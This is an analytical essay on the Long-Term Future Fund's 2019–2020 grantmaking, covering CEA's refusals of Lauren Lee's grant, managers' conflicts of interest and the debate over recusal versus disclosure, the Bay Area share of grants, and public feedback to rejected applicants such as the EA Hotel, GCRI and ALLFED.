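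The most careful critic of the grant did not object to the Harry Potter books and was happy for the fund to take a chance on promising newcomers, but thought an applicant with two years in the field should be able to show more concrete results. Lee had proposed one-to-one sessions, with reports on whether clients felt they had improved, along with talks or articles and workshops with feedback forms. She also suggested counting it as a good sign if respected organisations paid for her services. The commenter thought much of this resembled what CFAR already did, and asked why a former employee was better placed to do it. The commenter also saw a wider pattern of easy money for members of the Bay Area community, and others made the same charge against the fund.

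Another reader agreed that former staff should have money to fall back on, but doubted that it should come from the Long-Term Future Fund. Nobody directly answered the critic's question about results. Most of the measures Lee proposed would show whether clients were satisfied. Only organisations' willingness to pay would have tested whether they valued the work enough to give something up for it. If the grant was meant to support someone between jobs, a list of results was irrelevant, but the fund should then have described the grant that way.

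### What CEA's checks decided

CEA rarely overruled the managers, refusing only one of the 23 recommendations, but the managers could not override a refusal. They recommended Lee twice, and CEA refused each time for a different reason.

It's hard to tell from outside how CEA decided which grants it could pay. It paid McCaslin's $30,000, though Habryka had justified that grant in much the same way. McCaslin's application listed research questions, and a charity can probably defend paying for research more easily than paying for a year of trying things out. That is only a guess, because EA Funds didn't name the legal requirement that Lee's request failed to meet.

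The second refusal is more puzzling. A legal check protects the charity, but deciding what belongs in a long-term future fund is close to the job donors had given the managers. Judging a grant by the fund's history also seems odd so soon after CEA had appointed a new committee to find projects Beckstead had missed. In the April round, CEA had already paid for a Moscow café and a series of YouTube videos. In the round where it turned down Lee's revised request, the Long-Term Future Fund lists a $23,000 payment to Lynette Bye to coach effective altruists on productivity. EA Funds doesn't describe Lee's revised plan, so the two projects may have differed more than their short descriptions suggest.

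CEA could also affect a grant by taking time over it. The Kyiv olympiad was coming up soon, and a private donor could pay faster than a charity with checks to complete. The managers seem to have understood this problem. In the next round, Jake Coble wanted $10,000 for research and had an early deadline, so they sent in their recommendation for him before the others. He, too, is on the list of people the fund recommended but didn't pay.

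Private donors supported both Yagudin and Lee, so CEA's role in these two cases mainly affected who funded the projects, rather than whether they were funded. An applicant without such a donor would have had to give up or seek funding elsewhere. Donors to the fund could read several pages on why Habryka wanted to give away copies of a Harry Potter novel, but EA Funds explained each of CEA's two refusals of Lee's grant in a single sentence.

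## 2019 to 2020: conflicts of interest, referrals and the Bay Area

Others shared the critic's view that grants like Lauren Lee's were easy money for the Bay Area, but they often meant different things. Some objected that managers were funding their own friends and colleagues. Others thought that strangers had a worse chance of a grant, or that too much money went to one expensive part of California. Any of these can be true without the others. For example, in August 2019 Alex Zhu recommended a grant to a friend who was studying in Massachusetts. A committee with no friends among the applicants might still reject strangers because it had no time to check them.

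### Friends, housemates and colleagues

The managers disclosed these ties in their writeups for the April and August rounds of 2019:

| Recipient | Round | Amount | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFAR | April | $150,000 | Technically Oliver Habryka's employer |
| Anand Srinivasan | April | $30,000 | Co-founded a software company with Zhu |
| Connor Flexman | April | $20,000 | Lived in the same house as Habryka |
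| Stag Lynn | August | $23,000 | Was living with Zhu and doing odd jobs for him |
| Alexander Siegenfeld | August | $20,000 | Zhu's friend since university |
| Roam Research | August | $10,000 | Its chief executive was Zhu's friend and former housemate |

The three April recommendations totaled $200,000, or 22% of the round. Excluding CFAR, they made up 5%. In August the Long-Term Future Fund paid the other three a total of $53,000, or 13% of that round. Zhu wrote four explanations in August and disclosed a personal tie in three of them.

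Habryka recommended Flexman more hesitantly than he did most of that spring's applicants. He was the grant's main supporter on the committee, the two men shared a house, and he had seen no evidence of Flexman's judgment that an outsider could verify. He relied heavily on a strong recommendation from John Salvatier, who was developing ways for experts to pass on their skills. But Salvatier also had an interest in the grant, because he had asked for money to hire Flexman. Habryka preferred to give the money to Flexman directly, which left Flexman free to move to other research if the collaboration didn't work out.

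Managers were supposed to abstain when they had a conflict of interest. Habryka later explained that managers noted possible conflicts in the committee's spreadsheet, and their colleagues then considered whether they should withdraw. If a manager lived with an applicant, the committee usually looked for outside opinions and let the manager vote.

Zhu mentioned the company he had started with Srinivasan as part of Srinivasan's background, without calling it a conflict. Srinivasan had managed six engineers there for two years. Working with someone for that long tells you more about them than an interview can, but it also gives you reasons to want them to do well. A rule that prevents this bias will therefore usually exclude some of that knowledge.

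Lynn's case was harder to defend on those grounds. Zhu expected him to do more good by spending a year improving his skills than by finishing his degree or taking a full-time job, but didn't yet know what projects he would pursue. One possibility was to work as an unpaid assistant to a busy effective altruist. When the fund made the grant, Lynn was already doing odd jobs for Zhu, an arrangement that lasted about six weeks. To offset this conflict of interest, Zhu included a second opinion from Habryka, who praised Lynn's mathematics medals and his work for the summer programmes SPARC and ESPR. That gave donors some protection against favouritism by Zhu, but less against any bias the two managers shared, since Habryka knew Lynn through the same network.

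### The CFAR grants

CFAR's $150,000 was the largest grant recommendation of the spring. Habryka ran LessWrong, which received operational support from CFAR, so he was technically a CFAR employee. He added this disclosure to his writeup after publishing it. He said that LessWrong raised its own money and hired its own staff, and that he felt no pressure to hold back criticism of CFAR. He admitted that he was slightly more reluctant to speak harshly of individuals because he worked one floor away from them.

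In the Long-Term Future Fund's April report, Habryka credited CFAR's introductory workshops above all with teaching people to argue well. They taught Double Crux, for example, a technique in which two people who disagree look for an underlying belief that would change both their minds. He thought this mattered for AI risk because arguments about it are hard to test by experiment, so people need to be able to judge them by reasoning. He also believed the workshops had made some participants much more effective and drawn others into work on preventing extinction.

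Habryka was unsure that CFAR could keep this up. All its founding staff had left or, he believed, become less involved, though a conversation with one of them, Anna Salamon, made him less certain about her. The current staff didn't seem excited about the introductory workshops or seem to want to run more. CFAR was also struggling to attract talented people. He thought its staff had become more interested in personal productivity than in finding out what is true, which he cared about most.

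Habryka recommended the grant anyway because CFAR urgently needed money. CFAR had set up a panel to settle disputes in the community, and later felt it had made serious mistakes over one of the panel's decisions. It cancelled its autumn fundraiser because it thought asking for donations would be in poor taste before it had investigated and published a statement. Habryka agreed with that choice. He thought there was a good chance that, without a grant, CFAR would have to lay off much of its staff or do something else it couldn't reverse. He also liked the workshops for programmers that CFAR ran with MIRI, which depended on CFAR's instructors.

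Habryka hadn't had time to work out where CFAR was heading. The $150,000 grant was meant to help it avoid drastic cuts until the next round. He promised to investigate before then and form a firmer opinion of how much it should get.

In his disclosure, Habryka considered only the risk that he would be too polite about CFAR, and his several paragraphs of criticism suggest that he wasn't. He didn't consider that LessWrong, his own project, relied on CFAR for support and might have had to look for it elsewhere if CFAR had made deep cuts. The main argument for the grant was that it would prevent such cuts. Habryka may well have been right about CFAR, but another manager would have been a better person to make that argument.

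In August the managers recommended another $150,000 for CFAR, which other donors paid instead of the fund. This is mild evidence that somebody besides Habryka thought CFAR worth supporting, though funders in such a small field often know the same people. The sum was the same as in April, which suggests that the committee's support for CFAR had not changed.

### A draft for readers to criticise

On 5 February 2020, Habryka, in *Request for Feedback* (2020), published a draft conflict-of-interest policy for the fund. The managers expected many of their grants to go to people they already knew. The draft therefore seldom required recusal, which means stepping aside from a decision, and relied mainly on disclosure:

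| Tie to the applicant | What the draft required |
|---|---|
| Partner now or within the past year; close relative | Recusal, generally kept private |
| Serious relationship that ended earlier; partner's partner; housemate | Public disclosure if the manager voted and the fund made the grant |
| Close friend or partner who depended on the applicant for work or money | Public disclosure on the same terms |
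| Close friend; collaborator on a significant project | Disclosure |
| Ordinary friend | Nothing |

In his draft, Habryka tried to define the terms exactly. A relationship might count as serious after more than three dates or two weeks. A close friend was someone the manager had spent about four hours a month with over the past year, alone or in a small group. A project was significant if it had at least $10,000 at stake or took more than 50 hours. He also suggested disclosing less definite things, such as a past quarrel, a major favour, a competing project or an intense experience like a week-long silent retreat.

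Under these rules Habryka could still have voted for Flexman, and Zhu for Lynn and Siegenfeld, so the draft mostly matched what the managers already did about friends and housemates. CEA was also drafting a separate, much stricter policy on managers' own organisations. Under that policy, managers could not propose a grant to an organisation that employed them or had employed them in the past 12 months. They could argue against such a grant, but otherwise they had to stay out of the decision and could only supply neutral information. If CEA had applied this policy in April 2019, Habryka could not have recommended the grant to CFAR.

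### Recusal or disclosure?

Will Bradshaw thought Habryka's draft was too lax, and wanted managers to step aside from decisions about close friends and active collaborators. Ozzie Gooen, who had received two grants from the fund, asked why one manager couldn't deal with an applicant while another made the decision. That would also be less awkward for the managers' friends, who would worry less about being judged.

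Habryka replied that usually only one or two managers knew enough about a project to assess it, and they were also the most likely to have ties to it. The committee could not spend more than about an hour together on each grant. If a manager who knew the project stepped aside, the others would have to either take that person's word or miss some of the best grants, and their votes would mostly reflect how much they trusted their colleague. He preferred to gather more references and still count the vote of a manager with a weak conflict.

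Larks objected that the policy achieved nothing if managers with large conflicts still effectively made the decision, and argued that other managers should research the application themselves, which would also reduce any unfair advantage for people already in the community. Jonas Vollmer, one of the fund's advisers, saw little downside to recusal, since the recused manager could still pass on information and the other managers would have to investigate more carefully. In Habryka's experience, however, people who recused themselves stopped arguing for a grant, which made it much less likely to be approved. He worried that this would punish projects for getting to know their funders.

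He also said that a single manager investigated most grants while the rest provided basic oversight. The five-person vote therefore offered much less protection against bias from that manager's friendships than it suggests. Habryka was right that the fund would miss some good grants if it lost the only informed manager. But that manager's bias also matters more when a decision depends mostly on them, which strengthens the case for a second investigator.

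Ben Pace, who had helped Habryka write his 2019 explanations, pointed out that Open Philanthropy doesn't put extremely high weight on avoiding conflicts of interest, because the people who know a field best are often friends with those working in it. Larks thought the comparison failed because Open Philanthropy mainly advised a few wealthy people who could see private details and had influence over its staff. Donors to the fund, whom Larks compared to shareholders in a public company, had to rely on what it published.

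Other readers worried about how donors would react to the draft's mentions of drug use and "metamours", meaning a partner's other partners. One commenter, Howie, feared that this wording would make the fund look like the one whose staff took psychedelics with applicants, even if other funders had the same conflicts and described them more vaguely. Habryka answered that more than half of the clearest abuses of power through conflicts of interest he had seen, in effective altruism and elsewhere, came from romantic relationships, and that general policies had done almost nothing about them. He cared more about having a small group of dedicated donors than about reassuring everybody.

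An anonymous commenter thought that an outside board should handle past relationships and that the fund should never publish them. Hamish Hobbs suggested a simpler system, modelled on the Australian civil service, in which managers would report any tie that might look suspicious to one independent person, who would decide what to do and keep a private record. Habryka had raised the idea of a board himself, but later worried that extra boards would slow the fund down and leave nobody clearly responsible. Hobbs's proposal largely avoids this problem because it needs only one person and an exchange of emails.

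No version of disclosure helped rejected applicants, because the fund kept their names private and so would not publicly disclose a manager's past quarrel with someone it had turned down. Habryka regretted that this left many decisions without accountability but didn't know what else to do.

### What EA Funds adopted

According to the Long-Term Future Fund's *September 2020* (2020), some donors surveyed that year also wanted to know how the fund handled conflicts of interest, and EA Funds intended to introduce stricter rules on grants to managers' acquaintances.

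By March 2021 EA Funds had a conflict-of-interest policy but had not published it. Jonas Vollmer and Sam Deere (2021), in *EA Funds has appointed new fund managers*, mentioned that some of the people choosing the managers had recused themselves under it. A reader asked to see the policy, and Vollmer, who by then ran EA Funds, hoped to publish it within weeks. The reader asked again in January 2022, and Vollmer posted an unfinished internal version on the 13th.

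The policy reversed Habryka's draft. Managers who had a close friendship, romantic relationship or close working relationship with an applicant, or who shared a home with them, would normally stay out of both the discussion and the vote. They would also give up access to the document in which their colleagues assessed the applicant, so that the others could speak freely. They could still answer questions and offer an opinion, as a referee would. If nobody else could judge the application, EA Funds would try to pass it to another good funder. Failing that, it preferred a decision by someone with a conflict to no decision, provided the fund's chair and the head of EA Funds had discussed the case carefully. In severe cases, a manager who broke the rules could be removed and the grant money returned.

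Public disclosure became optional. Donors got the stricter rule that Bradshaw and Larks had wanted, but lost much of their ability to check whether managers followed it. Managers sometimes disclosed conflicts anyway. *Long Term Future Fund May 2021 grant recommendations* (2021) noted that Evan Hubinger, a temporary manager, had taken no part in the vote or final discussion on a grant to a researcher he was working with. EA Funds could have required a short note like this for every recusal, which would have given donors the information they needed without exposing anyone's private life.

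### Applicants the managers didn't know

Asked why the committee had rejected applications in April 2019, Habryka said sometimes a plan seemed good but he couldn't assess the applicant without spending time he didn't have. He thought this was probably why the list of grants favoured people the managers had already come across. A commenter found that understandable but very unfortunate, and wanted a fund where living near a manager or otherwise knowing one wasn't a key part of getting a grant.

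Habryka answered that he had never dealt directly with about 6 of the 14 recipients he'd written about, though the published list has 15 of his explanations. He said personal acquaintance mattered less than recommendations from people the managers trusted and good judgment shown in public, for instance on LessWrong or the EA Forum. One applicant had a referral from the economist Tyler Cowen, with whom Habryka had exchanged emails only once. Habryka gave the referral some weight because he respected Cowen's writing and grantmaking, but less than he might have because he didn't know how freely Cowen recommended people.

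This shows that an applicant didn't have to know Habryka, but not that a stranger had a fair chance. He said that somebody on the committee had at least an indirect connection to most applicants, and that he often found it very hard to judge a person's competence without such a connection or a public record. Whether six out of 14 is a high share depends on what share of all applicants were new to him, which outsiders couldn't tell because the fund didn't publish the names of the people it turned down.

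One commenter explained why a manager might prefer to fund acquaintances even without wanting to favour them. Assessing applications is tiring, but talking to people at parties is fun, and the manager can reuse what they learned about someone socially without extra work. The commenter still disliked the result, because it encouraged people to live in expensive places even when they could do their research anywhere.

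Habryka estimated that proper vetting would take 5 to 10 hours per application, or 250 to 500 hours for all of them. That total is right for about 50 applications, but the fund had received almost 100. At the same rate, those would take 500 to 1,000 hours, or 100 to 200 hours from each of five volunteers in about a month. His total may still be close to what the fund needed, since the managers could reject some applications quickly. Habryka mentioned some that had little to do with effective altruism and seemed to have been sent to many funders at once.

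### Ways to give strangers a better chance

Blind review, in which managers read applications without names, would stop them from favouring a friend, but the fund often backed people more than plans. Habryka was more impressed by Alex Turner's way of working than by his research topic, so he would have lost most of his reasons for supporting Turner if the application had been anonymous. Hiding names makes more sense for a first look at research proposals, with managers checking references afterwards.

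When EA Funds recruited managers in 2021, it removed the names from most of the candidates' test assignments before grading them. Candidates recommended by its own contacts did substantially better on average than those recommended by other candidates or community members. This is decent evidence that referrals can help predict ability. But EA Funds had invited all the candidates through its networks, partly because it found strangers harder to vet, so the results don't show how people from outside those networks would have done.

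In 2018, a commenter had urged the new committee to use peer review by outside specialists. This would help most with technical proposals. Zhu had arranged for MIRI's researchers to assess several recipients, but only after they had the money. However, the AI alignment field was so small that reviewers would often know the applicants too, and reviewing takes up researchers' time.

Paid staff would directly address the reason Habryka gave for the skew. From 2021, managers could choose to receive $40 an hour. At that rate, 1,000 hours of vetting would have cost $40,000, about 4% of what the committee recommended in April 2019. The real cost could be much higher if, as one commenter thought, full-time grantmakers would have to leave work of comparable importance. At $300 an hour, the value a donor had put on the managers' time, the same vetting would cost $300,000. Still, an assistant doesn't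 need a manager's judgment to telephone referees and read past work, and paid staff look like the best use of money among the four remedies.

The anonymous commenter on Habryka's draft wanted more managers with few ties to the Bay Area. This would make it easier to find a manager without a conflict of interest, and managers in different cities would know different people. Applicants with no connections in any of those cities would gain little from the change.

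### How much went to the Bay Area?

One critic of the April list called some of the grants "sinecures", or paid positions with little work, for people in the Bay Area. Another claim, that most of the managers lived there, was wrong and was corrected. Helen Toner, for example, was at Georgetown in Washington. In February 2020 Habryka said he was the only manager in the Bay Area.

The April writeups support only a rough count of the recipients, by where they lived or worked or where their project took place:

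| Place | Recommendations | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bay Area | 5 | $266,250 | 29% |
| Elsewhere | 6 | $180,900 | 20% |
| Unclear | 12 | $476,000 | 52% |

CFAR and MIRI received $200,000 of the Bay Area's total. The rest went to Flexman, to Lee and to Tessa Alexanian's biological risk meeting. The projects elsewhere were in or near Madrid, Moscow, Montreal and Zurich, at Harvard, and at the olympiads in Kyiv and St Petersburg. The Bay Area's share could be from 29% to 80%, depending on where the other 12 recipients were. In August, at least three of the 13 paid grants, worth $116,982, went to recipients outside California: a group helping British civil servants, a doctoral student at Oxford, and Siegenfeld at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

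These figures show that the fund supported people outside a local circle, but they don't show whether the Bay Area got more than its applicants deserved. Many people working on AI risk lived there, so even a fair committee might have given it a large share.

Where Habryka lived affected what he could find out. He wasn't sure that earlier AI Safety Camps had achieved much, but thought this might be because he had lost touch with people in Europe. He knew of no major ideas or unusually talented people from the Russian community behind the Kocherga café, but suspected that he had missed them because of the language barrier. He recommended both grants, partly because Europe and Russia had few similar projects, but wanted to talk to the organisers more before supporting either kind of project again.

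## Spring 2019: feedback to rejected applicants and the cost of openness

The managers turned down about three quarters of the spring applications. In the comments on the Long-Term Future Fund's recommendations, Oliver Habryka said he had told most applicants that he would give public feedback to anyone who asked for it there. He wrote separately to about seven people he thought feedback would help most. He promised to send them his comments directly and then ask whether he could publish them. When a reader asked for a list of runners-up, he declined to name anyone who hadn't agreed to it, but suggested that future application forms could include a box to tick for permission.

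This protected people's privacy, but anyone outside the group of seven who wanted an explanation had to announce their rejection on a forum that other funders read. Habryka wanted the discussion to be public partly because he hoped it would help him and other grantmakers understand subjects they knew less about.

The offer also took more time than he had. One applicant, who had applied for $12,375 to build a database of people working on extinction risks, asked in the comments for feedback. Habryka promised it within a few days, later apologised for the delay, and then said he would post it around the time of the next round's announcements.

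### Common reasons for saying no

Besides a lack of time for vetting and the $10,000 minimum, Habryka gave four reasons for rejecting applications. He thought some projects would probably turn out well but might do harm in a way the applicant hadn't considered, and explaining the danger would take a lot of work. For others, he couldn't understand the project's goals or how the applicant meant to reach them. He expected some plans to fail, often because they were very ambitious for their resources or because the applicant's earlier work wasn't good enough. He also rejected projects that had little to do with effective altruism.

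Habryka thought that if the managers didn't vet people they knew nothing about, the average grant would do more harm than good. He didn't defend this claim. When a small research grant fails, the result is usually a report that nobody reads, so the claim seems too strong for grants of that kind.

Feedback is especially important when a manager sees a danger that the applicant has missed, because the applicant may otherwise get money elsewhere and go ahead. According to Habryka, explaining a rejection also took a lot of effort in these cases. However, the four exchanges that he and the applicants published in detail were mostly about whether a project he respected was important enough to fund.

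### The EA Hotel

Habryka was close to supporting the EA Hotel, which offered free lodging in Blackpool. He saw it as a cheap safety net. People who are afraid of running out of money avoid risky projects and unconventional ideas, which he thought might produce most of the movement's value. Others had long talked about starting a community somewhere cheap, and he wanted to reward the person who had done it, even if the idea failed. He also expected the residents to be unusually dedicated, since they had been willing to move to Blackpool.

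That dedication also worried him, because young, committed people looking for direction could be easy targets for someone who wanted influence over them. He expected the hotel to attract people who had failed to get jobs or grants elsewhere and felt shut out, perhaps with good reason. Living together and away from everyone else, they might end up in a damaging conflict with the rest of the movement. He also doubted that the hotel's founder, Greg Colbourn, wanted to run it day to day, and he had nobody else to suggest. He thought the hotel was more likely to do net harm than most projects he had recommended, though probably not much.

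He also complained that the hotel had been too eager for newspaper coverage, which spread the message that free resources were available to anyone loosely connected with the movement.

Colbourn replied that the hotel had never sought coverage. *The Economist* had found the story on a blog, and he heard about the article while on holiday, three days before it went to press. He asked for more time but didn't get it. A journalist from *The Times* then arranged a phone call with him but came to the door with a photographer at the agreed time instead. Since then he had consulted people at CEA and 80,000 Hours and turned down about 20 media requests, including some from prime-time television. Few people from outside the movement had applied to stay, even after the articles.

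This changed Habryka's mind. When he published his feedback, he added a note that his point about the press was now "mostly false", though he still thought something had gone wrong. A commenter who had dealt with journalists at the Effective Altruism Foundation thought the hotel had done better than many groups do at first, but considerably worse than most of the movement's organisations would by then. Colbourn had already corrected Habryka by email, but publishing the correction let other people who had the same impression see that it was wrong.

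Habryka did not withdraw his other two concerns. On the culture, Colbourn said that the residents' average age was about 28, that most of them followed the same online discussions as everyone else, and that he too was wary of anyone seeking too much influence. A former guest added that people usually stayed for a matter of months, and that he had felt less cut off there than in Australia. These accounts are good evidence that the hotel wasn't isolated at the time, but weaker evidence against Habryka's fear of manipulation, since one persuasive resident could do a lot of damage even if the others were sensible.

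Colbourn largely agreed with Habryka about management. He didn't want the job permanently, and the interim manager worked part-time and would leave within a couple of months. But the hotel couldn't start hiring a replacement while its funding was insecure, so part of Habryka's objection was to a problem that a grant could have helped solve. Habryka seems to have seen this, because he leaned towards covering the hotel's costs for the next year. He was much less sure about helping it buy the house next door.

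The commenter who had experience with journalists wanted the hotel to vet its guests more carefully, because free lodging is a kind of grant and harmful projects may be especially common among people other funders have turned down. Habryka worried that a high bar would defeat the purpose, because someone planning to criticise a powerful person in the movement needs to trust that the safety net will still be there afterwards. The commenter eventually favoured only small changes.

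### The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute

The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI) studies threats to human civilisation, such as nuclear war. In the discussion under the forum post (Long-Term Future Fund, 2019), Habryka said he was "quite positive on this grant" and wrote mainly about what would have made him enthusiastic. GCRI's papers had pleasantly surprised him, especially one on occasions when nuclear war had nearly broken out. But neither he nor any other fund manager had read a GCRI paper before GCRI applied. He concluded that the papers were probably meant for policymakers, and he wasn't excited about reaching policymakers while researchers were still so confused about the basic questions.

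Seth Baum, who led GCRI, answered that it wrote not only for policymakers but also for effective altruists, risk experts, academics in neighbouring fields and companies working on AI. The nuclear paper was aimed at policymakers partly because its sponsor wanted it to be. Baum had noticed that people who don't do policy work are generally less comfortable with it than people who do, and he thought this was holding the community back. He also distinguished policy outreach from policy research, and argued that if nobody knows what to tell governments, that is a reason to fund research on the question.

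Baum's distinction addresses Habryka's worry about premature outreach, but not his doubt that GCRI was making progress on the most basic questions. Baum cited three broad papers as evidence of this progress. Habryka had read two of them and thought they mostly covered familiar material. He preferred the nuclear paper because it had improved his understanding of the world. Another reader agreed about the broad papers, and wished a different GCRI paper on nuclear war had gone deeper into the data.

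Baum pointed out that one of the broad papers had many authors and had to be cautious for all of them to support it. He also quoted Larks's judgment, from a yearly review of AI safety research, that the paper had a strong claim to become the standard reference on its topic. GCRI had always wanted to concentrate on the big questions, he said, but had almost never found funding for them. This is a common problem for small institutes, whose sponsors pay for narrow work that another funder then marks down for not being broad.

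Habryka asked what might count as progress. He suggested asking whether a paper would help the best people at MIRI, Open Philanthropy and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute make better decisions, though he admitted this was a poor test. Baum replied that those organisations had much larger budgets than GCRI, and that GCRI would spend more time finding out what they didn't know if someone funded it to help them.

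Baum also suggested that outside experts review proposals on subjects the managers didn't know well, and volunteered to review some himself. Habryka had said at the start that policy wasn't his field and that he held his opinions weakly. He later explained that he had supported the grant, so it would have been more important for Baum to address his colleagues' doubts. Baum said this hadn't been obvious to him. Baum had written a long and careful answer to one of his supporters, and nobody explained in the thread what the other managers' doubts were.

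### Food after a disaster

David Denkenberger led the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), which works on how to feed people after a catastrophe such as a nuclear winter. He had applied for a grant to study a different danger, the loss of electricity across a region or the whole world, which a solar storm, a high-altitude nuclear explosion or a computer virus could cause. Almost everything depends on electricity, including the extraction of fossil fuels. Protecting the grid would cost tens of billions of dollars, but Denkenberger thought that preparing to supply food, energy and communications without it would cost much less. The grant would have freed him from some of his teaching or paid for a graduate student.

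He had built a model comparing this work with AI safety. Using either his own estimates or those of Anders Sandberg, an Oxford researcher, he was more than 95% confident that preparing for the loss of electricity did more good per dollar than additional work on AI safety.

Habryka thought ALLFED's work was well-intentioned and of decent quality, but considered its cause less important than the others he supported. He thought ALLFED assumed that food shortages were the main route to collapse without first studying collapse more broadly. He also thought that having some of the team work remotely was a serious handicap for research, and that being based in Alaska would make it hard to recruit. He had had "relatively bad experiences" with some of the team, and had heard similar things from others. He apologised for writing more hurriedly than usual.

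In his reply, Denkenberger argued that a nuclear winter might kill everybody. Suppose there is enough stored food to keep a tenth of the population alive for the five years until farming recovers. If people share it equally, it lasts a tenth as long, and everyone starves after six months. He doubted that anyone could guard the food well enough to prevent this. Any survivors would have to rebuild without easily accessible fossil fuels and perhaps without the stable climate of the past 10,000 years.

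The arithmetic is right, but the conclusion depends on people sharing the food almost perfectly. In a famine, some farmers, soldiers and governments would probably keep more than their share, which is horrible but makes extinction less likely. Denkenberger's claim that people's intuitions about such disasters vary tremendously was better supported. ALLFED had asked eight researchers to compare preparing for failed harvests with work on AI, and their answers differed by a factor of nearly 10,000. Even the most pessimistic rated the two about equally. With so much disagreement, the result depends heavily on whom ALLFED asked, and people who study global catastrophes are more likely than most to think them worth studying. Still, Habryka gave his own low estimate without saying which of the model's numbers he would change.

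He had also responded mostly to ALLFED's work on food. Denkenberger pointed out that this application was about electricity, and that ALLFED had therefore studied water, shelter, transport and communications. He also described a team in London and Oxford and partners at several American universities, and he thought remote work let talented people contribute wherever they lived.

Denkenberger asked to hear privately about the bad experiences, and wondered whether they involved colleagues whose communication style might be hard for people unaware of neurodiversity. It was gracious of him to answer in public. Donors and other funders could now read that people found some of ALLFED's team difficult, but Habryka had given no details for the team to dispute. Denkenberger had asked for public feedback, but his colleagues may not have, and Habryka could have emailed him the sentence about them instead.

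### Jeffrey Ladish's unanswered questions

Jeffrey Ladish asked for money to spend five months studying whether anyone could usefully prepare to rebuild civilisation after a collapse. He planned to build on Nick Beckstead's work on whether shelters could help humanity recover. Ladish hoped to launch a project if the idea looked good, or otherwise to make a clear argument against it that would save someone else the trouble.

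Habryka had not heard of a likely collapse for which anyone could take concrete precautions. Several conversations with Ladish and a former ALLFED employee did little to change that, but they did convince him that the subject deserved more investigation and that Ladish would be a decent person to do it. He still thought that work to prevent catastrophes had a stronger claim on scarce money. He listed five questions and said that the right mixture of positive answers could change his mind. Ladish later spent a couple of months on the subject and gave brief answers:

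| Habryka's question | Ladish's answer |
|---|---|
| If a disaster killed less than 90% of people, would the population be likely to collapse completely? | No. He expected survivors to get back to 1950s technology within 500 years |
| Can anyone usefully predict what would hold up a recovery? | Yes, well enough to narrow down the possibilities |
| Could a disaster kill more than 90% of people but not everyone? | Perhaps an engineered pandemic or the worst kind of nuclear winter, but neither seemed very likely |
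| Could civilisation collapse for reasons other than the number of deaths? | Losing working governments could matter as much, but he didn't know what would destroy most of them without also killing a large share of the population |
| Would a rebuilt civilisation be better at avoiding extinction than ours? | He was very uncertain, but few people were working on improving its chances |

Ladish concluded that several kinds of collapse were plausible within a century, with a probability above 1%. A reader asked whether he meant each kind or all of them together. He expected most to be temporary, with a full recovery within decades or a couple of centuries. He thought governments were best placed to help, because even rich individuals lack the people and infrastructure to rebuild a society. He didn't have the skills or resources for a project on that scale, so he moved on to other risks.

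His findings broadly support Habryka's reluctance to fund a new organisation. They also suggest the study was worth doing, since it took one person a few months and kept him from starting a project he came to think he couldn't do well. But he gave only his conclusions, so readers couldn't check how he had reached them, though he said he might write a longer post at some point. One reader asked him to put numbers on words like "likely".

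### Would harsh questions teach managers to say less?

The April post had more than 180 comments by the time one reader summarised the discussion. Some people thought the most open grantmaker in the movement was being punished for its openness. The reader who had compared the report favourably with GiveWell's complained that Habryka now had to defend 14 detailed explanations against trivial, uncharitable and sometimes rude objections, and that this would discourage anyone from writing such a report again. This reader wanted people to be charitable, leave out unimportant questions and make the rest easy to answer. Another commenter suspected that hostility towards earlier managers had already made it hard for EA Funds to recruit, and asked critics to spend as much time on the grants they liked as on those they disliked.

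A third commenter compared the critics to a parent whose grown-up child rarely calls. When the child does call, the parent complains that the calls are rare, so the child waits even longer to call again. The commenter expected harsh comments to make people less willing to become grantmakers, even less willing to publish their reasons, and least willing to answer questions about them. Applicants might also refuse to let managers discuss their proposals publicly, for fear of ridicule.

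On the other side, a potential applicant argued that nobody improves without criticism. This person wrote that people who direct a movement's money steer the movement, so they should cherish every objection, even one made in bad faith, and that negative feedback only hurts people who can't accept failure. Someone replied that the post already had more than 100 comments and the managers needed better criticism rather than more of it.

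The reply is persuasive. The comments that had corrected Habryka, on the cost of processing a grant or on who had facilitated a conversation, were specific and mostly polite. A fund that needs unpaid volunteers who enjoy abuse will also have few managers. But critics can't always tell beforehand which of their doubts will be useful, and a rule against unimportant questions would probably discourage newcomers more than insiders.

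The rudest comment came from an anonymous critic who sarcastically listed several grants, including the Harry Potter books and "unsuccessful" YouTube videos. One reader defended it as a reminder to be very sure of one's reasoning before funding something that looks absurd from outside. Habryka replied that weirdness is a poor guide to whether a project will do good, but the best predictor of whether a big funder in the movement will reject it. Another reader objected less to the tone than to the way the critic hinted at problems without explaining them. This reader said nobody could answer properly because the critic hadn't said what would count as success for the videos or why giving people books was silly.

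### Rules, gut reactions and pay

One commenter proposed that critics state the general rule they wanted the fund to follow. Someone who objected to a grant to a particular person, for example, could instead say that managers should step aside from decisions about their friends. This would make criticism less personal and more useful for later rounds. EA Funds eventually adopted a policy close to that example.

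Habryka agreed that the discussion should end in rules the fund could apply, but he didn't want people to hold back objections until they had a rule to propose. A good objection may start as a feeling that is hard to put into words. When someone replied that people should filter their first reactions, he explained that he meant reporting them carefully. A critic could describe the facts, then how they felt about them, then what they concluded, and finally ask for a change. They could stop at any step but shouldn't skip straight to the judgment. This is kinder to the person being criticized, but hard for someone who has just read about a grant they find outrageous.

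Others wanted to pay managers for answering questions. The person who suggested it thought the community was relying on Habryka's goodwill, and that payment would make answering a duty rather than a favour. Habryka said he didn't need the money, but someone pointed out that his successor might. Another commenter thought managers' regular employers should deal with this instead. The proposer also recognised the risk that paid managers would miss the point, for instance by answering many questions badly.

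A more practical suggestion was to spend about 5% of the fund's money, or roughly $46,000 for the spring round, on permanent staff. They could have answered routine questions, removed unsuitable applications, helped to write the reports and sent every rejected applicant a few lines of private feedback. The feedback would have been fairly generic, but most applicants would have got more than they did in 2019, without having to ask in public. The staff couldn't have replaced Habryka in the arguments about GCRI or the hotel, because only he could explain what he thought. When the Long-Term Future Fund invited questions in December 2020, it still described its managers as volunteers.

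### Habryka's verdict

Once the discussion had died down, a reader asked Habryka which comments had helped, which had been emotionally draining, and whether he could keep explaining grants and answering questions at this level of detail. Habryka replied that he had complicated thoughts but was "quite happy with the reception" and thought the conversations had turned out well. He was short of time, so he put off a fuller answer until he had published the next set of explanations.

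In a January 2020 Long-Term Future Fund post, he attributed the shorter explanations for the November round to a heavy workload and said he planned to add more detail within weeks. He was still willing to answer comments. In the fund's April 2020 report, he wrote that the pandemic had disrupted those plans. He had also decided to spend less time on the fund because he had become less excited about how much good additional work on it could do. He gave no specific reasons for being less excited, but hoped to explain them later.

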